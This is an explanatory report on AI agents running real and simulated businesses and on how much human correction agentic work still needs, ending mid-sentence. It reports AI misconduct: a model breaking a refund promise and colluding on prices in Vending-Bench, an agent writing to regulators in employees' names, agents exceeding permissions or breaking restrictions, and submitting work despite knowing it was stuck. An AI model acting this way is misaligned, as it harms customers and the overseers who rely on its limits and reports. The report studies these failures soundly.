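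Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna claimed in *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day and went to a human "Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties. A model's account of its own work is weak evidence of how it behaves. But even if this one is accurate, the Board couldn't have helped with the attendance policy, because Luna would have had to remember the policy to ask about it.

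The clerks corrected some of Luna's mistakes without reporting them. One clerk, Felix Carson, told *IEEE Spectrum* that when Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the instruction because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Carson still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

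The shop stopped working where the clerks had no authority to fill in for Luna. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the clerk on duty wasn't allowed to take any form of payment. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna and trying payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken.

### The café in Stockholm

Mona, the agent that ordered eggs for a kitchen with no stove, started with a budget of 300,000 kronor, or roughly $30,000. Business was fairly good at first, and the café took in 44,000 kronor in two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. But Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that less than $5,000 of the budget remained. By June the balance was 18,486 kronor, about 6% of the starting budget.

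As with the boutique, it is hard to judge from the balance how well the café is doing. The count began on 15 March, a month before the café opened, and most of the money was gone within weeks of the opening. Much of it probably paid for equipment and initial stock, which any new café has to buy.

The individual mistakes are more informative. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison. Canned tomatoes keep longer but are wrong for fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. To apply for outdoor seating, Mona sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen. It also wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees, which could have caused more serious trouble than the bad orders.

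At some point Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a June visit, when the barista Kajetan Grzelczak said the new version was less relaxed. It checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. But Mona hadn't bought any, and most of the menu was unavailable.

Mona had less than $2,000 left, so the new model may have had a sensible reason not to reorder. Andon Labs switched models to compare them, but Gemini had started with a full budget and GPT-5.5 took over a café that was nearly broke. One barista's impressions aren't enough to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the budget.

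Mona also arranged a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning, when nobody was there and the driver had no key or door code. It booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. Someone from Andon Labs lives nearby and helps with the till and technical problems, but she rarely comes in, so the baristas deal with most of the consequences.

### No human manager to compare with

It is hard to judge the AI managers from the losses alone, because nobody has run the same boutique or café under a human manager. Many new shops lose money in their first few months, and a boutique that has to clear $500 a day to break even would be difficult for anyone. According to The Next Web, Andon Labs never expected the boutique to be profitable. Some customers also come only because an AI is in charge, which raises sales, while others may dislike ordering soda by telephone.

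Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in how these stories turn out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the boutique has no clear purpose except as marketing for the company. That is probably too harsh, since the founders have said from the start that they want to find out where agents fail. But Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the company's main business is testing models for AI developers before release, so an alarming failure is good advertising. A success helps promote Pion, an agent for running other people's businesses, which the company began offering in September.

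Press stories are good evidence that certain kinds of failure happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often. If Luna makes 30 decisions a day, it will have made about 4,500 in five months, and the press has covered perhaps a dozen of its mistakes. Reporters have little reason to write about an order of greeting cards that arrived on time, or a dull mistake that a clerk fixed.

### A simulated vending machine

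Andon Labs also has a test that avoids some of these problems by giving every model the same business. In Vending-Bench, first published in early 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year, during which the agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Some deliveries fail, and some customers ask for refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

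Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would end the year with about $63,000. The scores below come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

| Model | Final balance | Share of the $63,000 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 5.7% |

Newer models have done better. In a variant where several models compete on the same street, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition changes how much a vending machine can earn, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

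Models make money in the simulation and lose it in the Cow Hollow boutique, but a manager could be equally good at both and still go broke in the boutique. The simulated results weren't especially good. Opus 4.6 reached about an eighth of what Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could, and its balance after a whole year would pay the boutique's rent for only about a month.

The simulation also rewards behaviour that could lose a real shop its regular customers or land it in court. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to send it because every dollar mattered. In the competitive version, it agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so it may have been following them literally.

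The simulation also leaves out much of what went wrong in the real businesses. Everything in it reaches the agent as text, so there are no locked doors at dawn or electrical covers that look like coasters. The agent doesn't have to write a rota for people who can quit. The models also differed, as the boutique ran on Sonnet 4.6 and the café on Gemini and GPT-5.5. Vending-Bench can show that one model is better than another at running a simple business for a long time, but not whether the better model could run a café.

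### Why the shops went wrong

The same bad order could have several causes, and each would need a different remedy. Sometimes the causes can be told apart by what happened once somebody supplied what was missing.

Lost memory is the clearest explanation for what happened with the attendance policy. Luna had the rule in storage and could use it as soon as someone told it to look. More storage wouldn't have helped, but a program that displayed the policy whenever a clerk arrived late might have. Memory can't explain every failure, though. In their paper on the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson found that even the best models had runs that broke down, for example after they misread a delivery schedule. They found no clear connection between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up.

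Some of the mistakes seem to come from a lack of information. Mona had never seen the street it drew for the police and may not have known that the Sunday driver had no key, but it could have asked a barista for a photo or a door code. In another case, a customer gave Claudius the information it needed by telling it that nobody would pay $3 for a Coke Zero beside a staff fridge full of free ones, but Claudius left the drink where it was.

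Anthropic blames many of Claudius's losses on eagerness to please, which it suspects comes from training models to be helpful. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes another case, in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 let a customer buy credit at happy-hour prices and spend it later. If happy-hour prices are 20% lower, a customer who pays $8 today gets $10 worth of goods next week, so the shop is in effect borrowing money at 25% interest for a week. The agent seemed to focus more on the trust score that the same customer had asked it to include in every message than on this cost. Andon Labs acknowledges that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff.

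But Claude doesn't always give money away. In the simulation, it didn't refund the customer with the expired Snickers bar. The simulation used a newer model, harsher instructions and simulated customers, and any of these might explain the difference. Telling an agent to care only about profit so that it will be less generous could make it cheat people.

An agent that is eager to please loses much more money when customers set out to trick it. One Anthropic employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on the chief executive's name, and Claudius then announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected to run the business. Futurism reports that when Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the system, the system started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Few shops have customers this determined to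 trick them, so other shops would probably lose less. In the second phase, Claudius mostly did well with customers who dealt with it in good faith. There is no sign that trickery caused the losses at the boutique or the café.

The remaining failures came from poor judgement about what to buy. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale, and it kept ordering candles in every size and scent. Poor memory or missing information doesn't explain ordering 1,000 seat covers for two clerks, and no customer had talked Luna into it. It is harder to say how much worse Luna was at choosing stock than an ordinary new shop owner, because people also open boutiques with stock that nobody wants.

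The agents could also be quite practical when someone described the problem to them. Grzelczak wanted a proper sandwich fridge for the café, but Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate instead. When he explained that the sandwiches were going bad before anyone bought them, Mona agreed that the staff should stop making them in advance.

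## How much human correction open-ended work still needs

The stories about the AI-run shops describe people stepping in, but they don't give the share of jobs that needed help. AI companies and independent testers have measured this for other kinds of work, mostly programming and AI research. Their figures suggest that agents finish much more on their own than they did a year ago, but that people still have to help with most jobs that would take a person half a day.

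Success rates published in 2026 for demanding work included 76% at Anthropic, 35% at OpenAI and 16% on a set of freelance projects. They differ mostly because they count different things.

### Different ways of counting

A company could truthfully publish any of several figures for the same agent's work. Suppose the agent gets ten jobs. It finishes four alone, three after one correction each and one after five corrections, and it fails the other two without anyone stepping in. It has finished 80% of the jobs, but only 40% unaided. Half of the finished jobs needed help, and there were 0.8 corrections per job. If the client then rejects one of the four unaided jobs, the share accepted without any correction is 30%.

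Another measure is how long an agent works before it stops or someone interrupts it. This is even harder to interpret, because a faster model may do the same job in less time and so score lower. All the measures also depend on which jobs people hand over. If people give an agent harder work as it improves, its success rate may not rise.

Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks at Anthropic was 76% in May 2026, according to gentic.news, but that figure probably includes sessions in which people helped. OpenAI's 35% figure covers only work that agents did on their own.

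### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It defines a turn as the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than about 45 minutes by January 2026.

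The threshold rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more independence than people were giving them. That may be true, but people may also have withheld work the agent would have got wrong. The records can't show what would have happened if people had let the agent continue.

New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users let Claude run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, so the higher interruption rate doesn't mean that Claude made more mistakes for experienced users. They may also have given it harder work.

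Many of the interruptions weren't corrections either. The table shows the most common reasons for each kind of stop, as classified by Claude.

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
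| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments.

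The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If people had merely stopped checking, the success rate would probably not have risen. But Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, and language models tend to rate a job as successful when an agent confidently reports that it is done.

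Outside Claude Code, Anthropic could see only single actions by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when none was involved. People may supervise complex work less closely because approving each of several hundred steps is impractical, not because agents need less help with it.

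### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would have needed. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. If open-ended work is harder to judge, the figures mostly describe work that is easy to check.

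In a November update, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The rate varied widely by type of work. The table includes two figures reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Finished unaided |
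|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train or test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

All of these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the product. The company warns that the rise may partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate. The figures would overstate the models' improvement if researchers learned to delegate the jobs that agents do well, and understate it if they began delegating harder ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

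The figures also leave out most of the open-ended part of research, because people still choose what to work on. In September, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. In the November update, researchers on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. Some who worked on the first stage of training said agents had contributed ideas too.

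Even if each job needs less correction, a supervisor may have more to do. Suppose a researcher used to give agents two long jobs a day and 87% of those jobs needed help or failed, which is fewer than two problem jobs a day. If the researcher now assigns ten a day and the rate is 65%, there are between six and seven problem jobs a day. Such an increase is plausible, since by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once.

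Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who directs it.

The only outside check so far came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR learned that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, but saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.

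### Time horizons

METR's better-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't depend on what a company's staff choose to delegate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. More recently they have doubled about every four months.

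To calculate a horizon, METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the agents' chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

A horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, based on how long the task takes a person. It is often mistaken for the time an agent can work alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for instance, describes METR as finding that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. But 16 hours is how long a person would take, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The horizon therefore can't be compared directly with the 45-minute turns in Claude Code.

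For someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone, a 50% chance of success is rarely good enough. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Its curve has the form

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)ᵏ,

where *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours, roughly METR's figures for Mythos Preview. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and 16 / 4 is also four, so *k* is 1. The same curve then gives the lengths for stricter requirements.

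| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result. The real curve may also have a different shape. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a tenfold increase.

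### Why the recent values are unreliable

METR warns on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model often fails. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. Once a model can do most of the longest ones, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

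Even a reliable time horizon would apply mainly to tidy work, because METR's tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a test that a computer can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured horizons in other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons had grown at similar rates in many of these fields, but their lengths differed greatly.

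In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, when agents ran research projects from start to finish, they handled the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers.

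In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. He uses Google's and OpenAI's own data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures include an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous or impossible requests.

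OpenAI's two October figures, 46% success on tasks of about three hours and 35% on tasks of about six hours, allow a rough check. If success follows the same kind of curve as METR's, they imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours and 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes, which is close to Naam's estimate. An extrapolation from two points proves little, but it shows how a company can report that agents finish nearly half of its three-hour tasks while a person who needs an 80% success rate can delegate only very short ones.

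Naam's comparison with benchmarks is less reliable. He says benchmarks overstate real performance by 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google, but those ratios use horizons he extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. METR's measured 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. Part of that gap was expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may need only a tenth of the time. Researchers also don't give AI a random sample of their work.

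### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects well enough to satisfy a client. It consists of 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale AI says the median project takes about 11.5 hours of professional work and is priced at $200.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The agent gets the same brief as the professional and has to deliver the whole project without help. Human evaluators then compare the two results.

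When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best rate had risen to 16.1%, or about 39 projects, by July 2026. That is a large improvement in nine months, and models released since then may do even better. But the best agent in July still fell short on about five out of six projects.

A rate of 16.1% can be enough to make an agent worth trying. Suppose a person charges $200 for a project, an attempt by the agent costs $5, and checking the result costs $20. If the client tries the agent first and hires the person when it fails, the expected cost at an automation rate of *a* is

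25 + 200(1 − *a*).

Trying the agent first brings the average cost below $200 only if *a* is above 12.5%. At the 2.5% rate, it would raise the average to $220. At 16.1%, it would lower the average to about $193, as long as the person checking never accepts bad work.

The index doesn't measure how much correction the failed projects needed. One rejected animation might need a single comment from the client, and another might need a complete redo, but both count as failures. Human freelancers usually get such comments along the way. In this respect the index may underestimate how useful agents are to a client willing to supervise them a little.

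In another respect, the index may overestimate what agents can do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already found the client, worked out what the client wants and written it down. Brand and Burnham conclude that even high scores wouldn't mean an agent could do a whole job in one of these professions.

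### Half a million lines in eleven days

An impressive recent case of lightly supervised work is the rewriting of Bun, a program developers use to run and test JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted fewer crashes, so he had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

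The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided the work among four groups of 16 agents, which translated the code in about two days. Two other agents checked each batch of changes for faults before it was added to the code. None of the translated code compiled at first, meaning it could not yet be turned into a working program. There were about 1,600 errors, or one for every 335 lines of the original, and Claude fixed them in about 12 hours.

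Sumner had to intervene. He banned slow commands that were holding the agents up, and when the work still went too slowly, he divided it up differently. These corrections concerned how the agents worked together, not individual lines of code, which is partly why one person could supervise 64 of them. It also helped that he had created the program.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public. He wrote that Claude Code had run on the new version of Bun since June and that hardly anyone had noticed. Willison was able to check part of this account. He looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any public release, which is consistent with what Sumner wrote.

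The rewrite was enormous but not very open-ended, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the compiler listed many of the mistakes. An agent asked to decide whether Bun should be rewritten, or what developers would want from it next year, would have had no such help.

### Whether errors compound

A common argument against leaving agents alone is that small errors add up. If a job has 20 steps, each step has a 95% chance of being right, and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is

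0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

With 100 steps it is below 1%. On this view, agents will keep needing supervision on long jobs even if they become very good at each step.

But the argument assumes that an error stays in the work once the agent has made it. Suppose the agent notices and repairs four errors in five. Only 1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of success rises to

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

If *e* is the error rate per step and *r* is the share of errors that the agent repairs, the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. Errors still compound, but repairs slow this down. At a 5% error rate, an agent that repairs four errors in five has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, about the same chance as an agent that repairs none has of completing 20.

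Repair can also go wrong. An agent may spoil a correct step by "fixing" it, as GPT-4 did when it replaced correct colourings of a network with wrong ones. If this happens to one correct step in 100, the chance of completing 20 steps falls from 82% to 67%. An agent may also notice an error but fail to repair it. If it notices 90% of its errors but repairs only half of those, the chance of completing 20 steps is 57%.

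The four-in-five figure is an assumption, and repair rates probably vary a lot by type of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, so agents seem to have become better at repair. Repair works best when something outside the model points out the error, as the compiler did for Bun. Without such a signal, agents have tended to approve their own faulty code, and the agents that wrote research papers often responded to valid criticism by adding qualifications instead of doing better experiments.

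In the simple version of the argument, errors occur at a constant rate, so doubling the length of a job squares its chance of success. In OpenAI's figures, tasks of two to four hours succeeded 46% of the time, so tasks of four to eight hours should have succeeded about 21% of the time (0.46²). The actual rate was 35%. Long jobs therefore go wrong less often than a constant error rate would imply, perhaps because agents repair some errors, or because researchers hand over long jobs only when they seem suitable.

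METR's results suggest another reason, which is that failures are not spread evenly over tasks. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result all six times, rather than about two thirds.

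Many failures therefore happen because the agent lacks something the task requires, rather than by chance, and it will probably fail again until someone supplies what is missing. If a person can learn from past results which kinds of task these are, supervision becomes easier, because the agent can do the other kinds unsupervised. Supervision is harder when the agent has to identify these tasks itself, since agents' forecasts of their own success are not much better than chance at telling them from the rest.

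### Ability and permission

An agent may also need a person's permission to do something it is able to do. About a quarter of Claude's listed reasons for stopping were requests for access or approval, and a better model would still need to make them. In 2026 some agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, and OpenAI paused part of its training while it tightened its controls. Even if an agent has shown that it can complete jobs without correction, it may still exceed its permissions.

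## Deciding when a person must be asked

A person can let an agent work alone and answer when it asks for help, rather than watching it constantly. For this to work, the agent has to notice that it is missing information, recognize that it can't find the answer itself, and ask before doing anything that depends on the answer. The person has to be reachable, know the answer, and keep reading requests carefully even after dozens of them.

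Agents are usually overconfident, so one that asks a person only when its confidence is low may ask too rarely. One method for robots avoids part of this problem by checking the model's confidence against past cases.

### How KnowNo decides to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented the method, KnowNo, in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and each option's score is the probability the model gives to its letter.

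In Ren and colleagues' example, microwaving the plastic bowl scores 0.44 and microwaving the metal one scores 0.41. Two steps that put a bowl in a waste bin score 0.08 and 0.03. The cut-off is 0.21, so both microwaving options pass, and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If only one option had passed, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Someone first collects past cases and marks the right option in each. For each case, the program calculates

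*κ* = 1 − (score of the right option),

so *κ* is high when the model gave the right option a low score. With *N* past cases and an error limit of *ε*, the program sorts the values of *κ* and takes the *k*th smallest, where

*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.

For 19 past cases and a 10% error limit, *k* = (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest value is 0.79, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − 0.79 = 0.21.

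This works because, if the new case is the same sort as the 19 old ones, its *κ* is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks when all the cases are ranked together. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance, or 90%, of being among the lowest 18, and whenever it is, the right option passes the cut-off.

This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. If the model often gives the right option a low score, the cut-off falls, more options pass and the robot asks more often. In the kitchen cases, plans made with GPT-3.5 were right about as often as those made with Google's PaLM 2-L, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM 2-L.

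### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over many possible sets of past cases, and the rate for a single set can be much lower. With only 19 cases, about one set in 12 would give a cut-off that keeps the right option less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off, which made the guarantee hold for 99% of sets. Labelling the 400 cases took them 1.5 to 4 hours.

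The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. If the robot moves from an office kitchen to a chemistry laboratory, the guarantee no longer holds for the old cut-off, and the method gives no warning. Even in the same kitchen, the limit applies to all cases together, so if 5% of instructions involve something dangerous, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still stay within a 10% limit.

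The robot must also have an accurate description of the scene and be able to carry out the chosen step, and the person must answer correctly. In the kitchen trials, with an error limit of 15%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. Without help, it completed the task 51% of the time.

KnowNo needed less help than a simpler method that planned equally well but asked for help in 81% of the kitchen trials. But in a sorting task with several steps, KnowNo still needed help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary work should require fewer questions.

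Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions and extend the method. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model for use with conformal prediction, so that fewer options pass the cut-off and fewer requests for help are needed. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that looks at images and checks a robot's proposed actions. KnowNo's error limit treats all mistakes as equally bad, whereas *CATWAY* (2026) also considers how serious each mistake is.

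### Whether agents ask useful questions

KnowNo's robot considers only a short list of options at each step, whereas an agent working on a software project first has to realise that there is something to ask about.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators made three to five necessary facts in each task missing, vague or contradictory. One task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about these gaps. The table shows the share of gaps the agents never asked about, the share of their questions that were not about a gap, and the share of tasks they solved in at least one of three attempts.

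| Tasks | Model | Gaps missed | Needless questions | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 86% | 5% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 86% | 17% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 89% | 35% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 91% | 39% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 44% | 67% | 2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 73% | 48% | 67% | 1% |
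| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 53% | 85% | 5% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65% | 74% | 69% | 9% |

The drop in solved tasks is about as large as one would expect from the missed gaps. A database task had four gaps on average, and an agent had to close all of them to solve it. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of asking about each gap, it would close all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once on 36% of tasks, close to the 39% it actually solved.

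The needless questions are harder to judge, because a sensible question counts as needless if it isn't about a gap the annotators listed. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that operate everyday apps, leaves needless questions out of its score because its tasks often have several valid solutions, so an extra question may be reasonable.

The GPT models mostly acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. Claude was better at noticing, but it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Asking questions at the start wouldn't have solved the problem, because Claude found only 11% of the gaps when it had to ask without looking at the database.

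On the leaderboard for Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27.7% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 24.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

Some models ask too many questions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from long tasks and gave agents a simulated user to question. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts, which raised its success rate from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But across all the tasks, 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked questions included unnecessary ones.

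When Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions, and the answers raised its average score by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was very busy and that it should not interrupt over minor details, it asked 124 questions, and the answers raised its score by 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions added only 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the other 124, so Sonnet seems to have dropped mostly the less useful ones.

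Agents are worst at asking about rules that nobody has mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks with different parts of the instructions removed. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs and broke the restriction in all of those runs. The test is harsh, since a new employee might also break an unstated rule, but a careful employee would sometimes ask for permission, and the agents seldom did.

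Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked had received complete instructions. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restriction was missing. The software that runs the agents' loop also affected how often they asked. They asked in 26.6% of runs with one program and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

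Developers can train agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for useful questions and penalised it for needless ones. The model improved on both counts, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. Another training method, *CLEAT* (2026), produced an agent that asked questions about 86% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time. Adding a stage for questions is a cruder remedy. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, this helped agents find more of the missing information and complete more tasks, but they also asked more needless questions.

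### When a review pays

Pu and colleagues write that an ideal agent would ask whenever the expected value of the answer is greater than the cost of the interruption. A person can use a similar comparison to decide which work to review. Let *p* be the probability that a job contains an error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, *d* the chance that a reviewer does, and *c* the cost of the review. The review pays if

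*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose 4% of an agent's orders contain an error that would cost $300, and a reviewer catches 70% of those errors. A review then saves an average of

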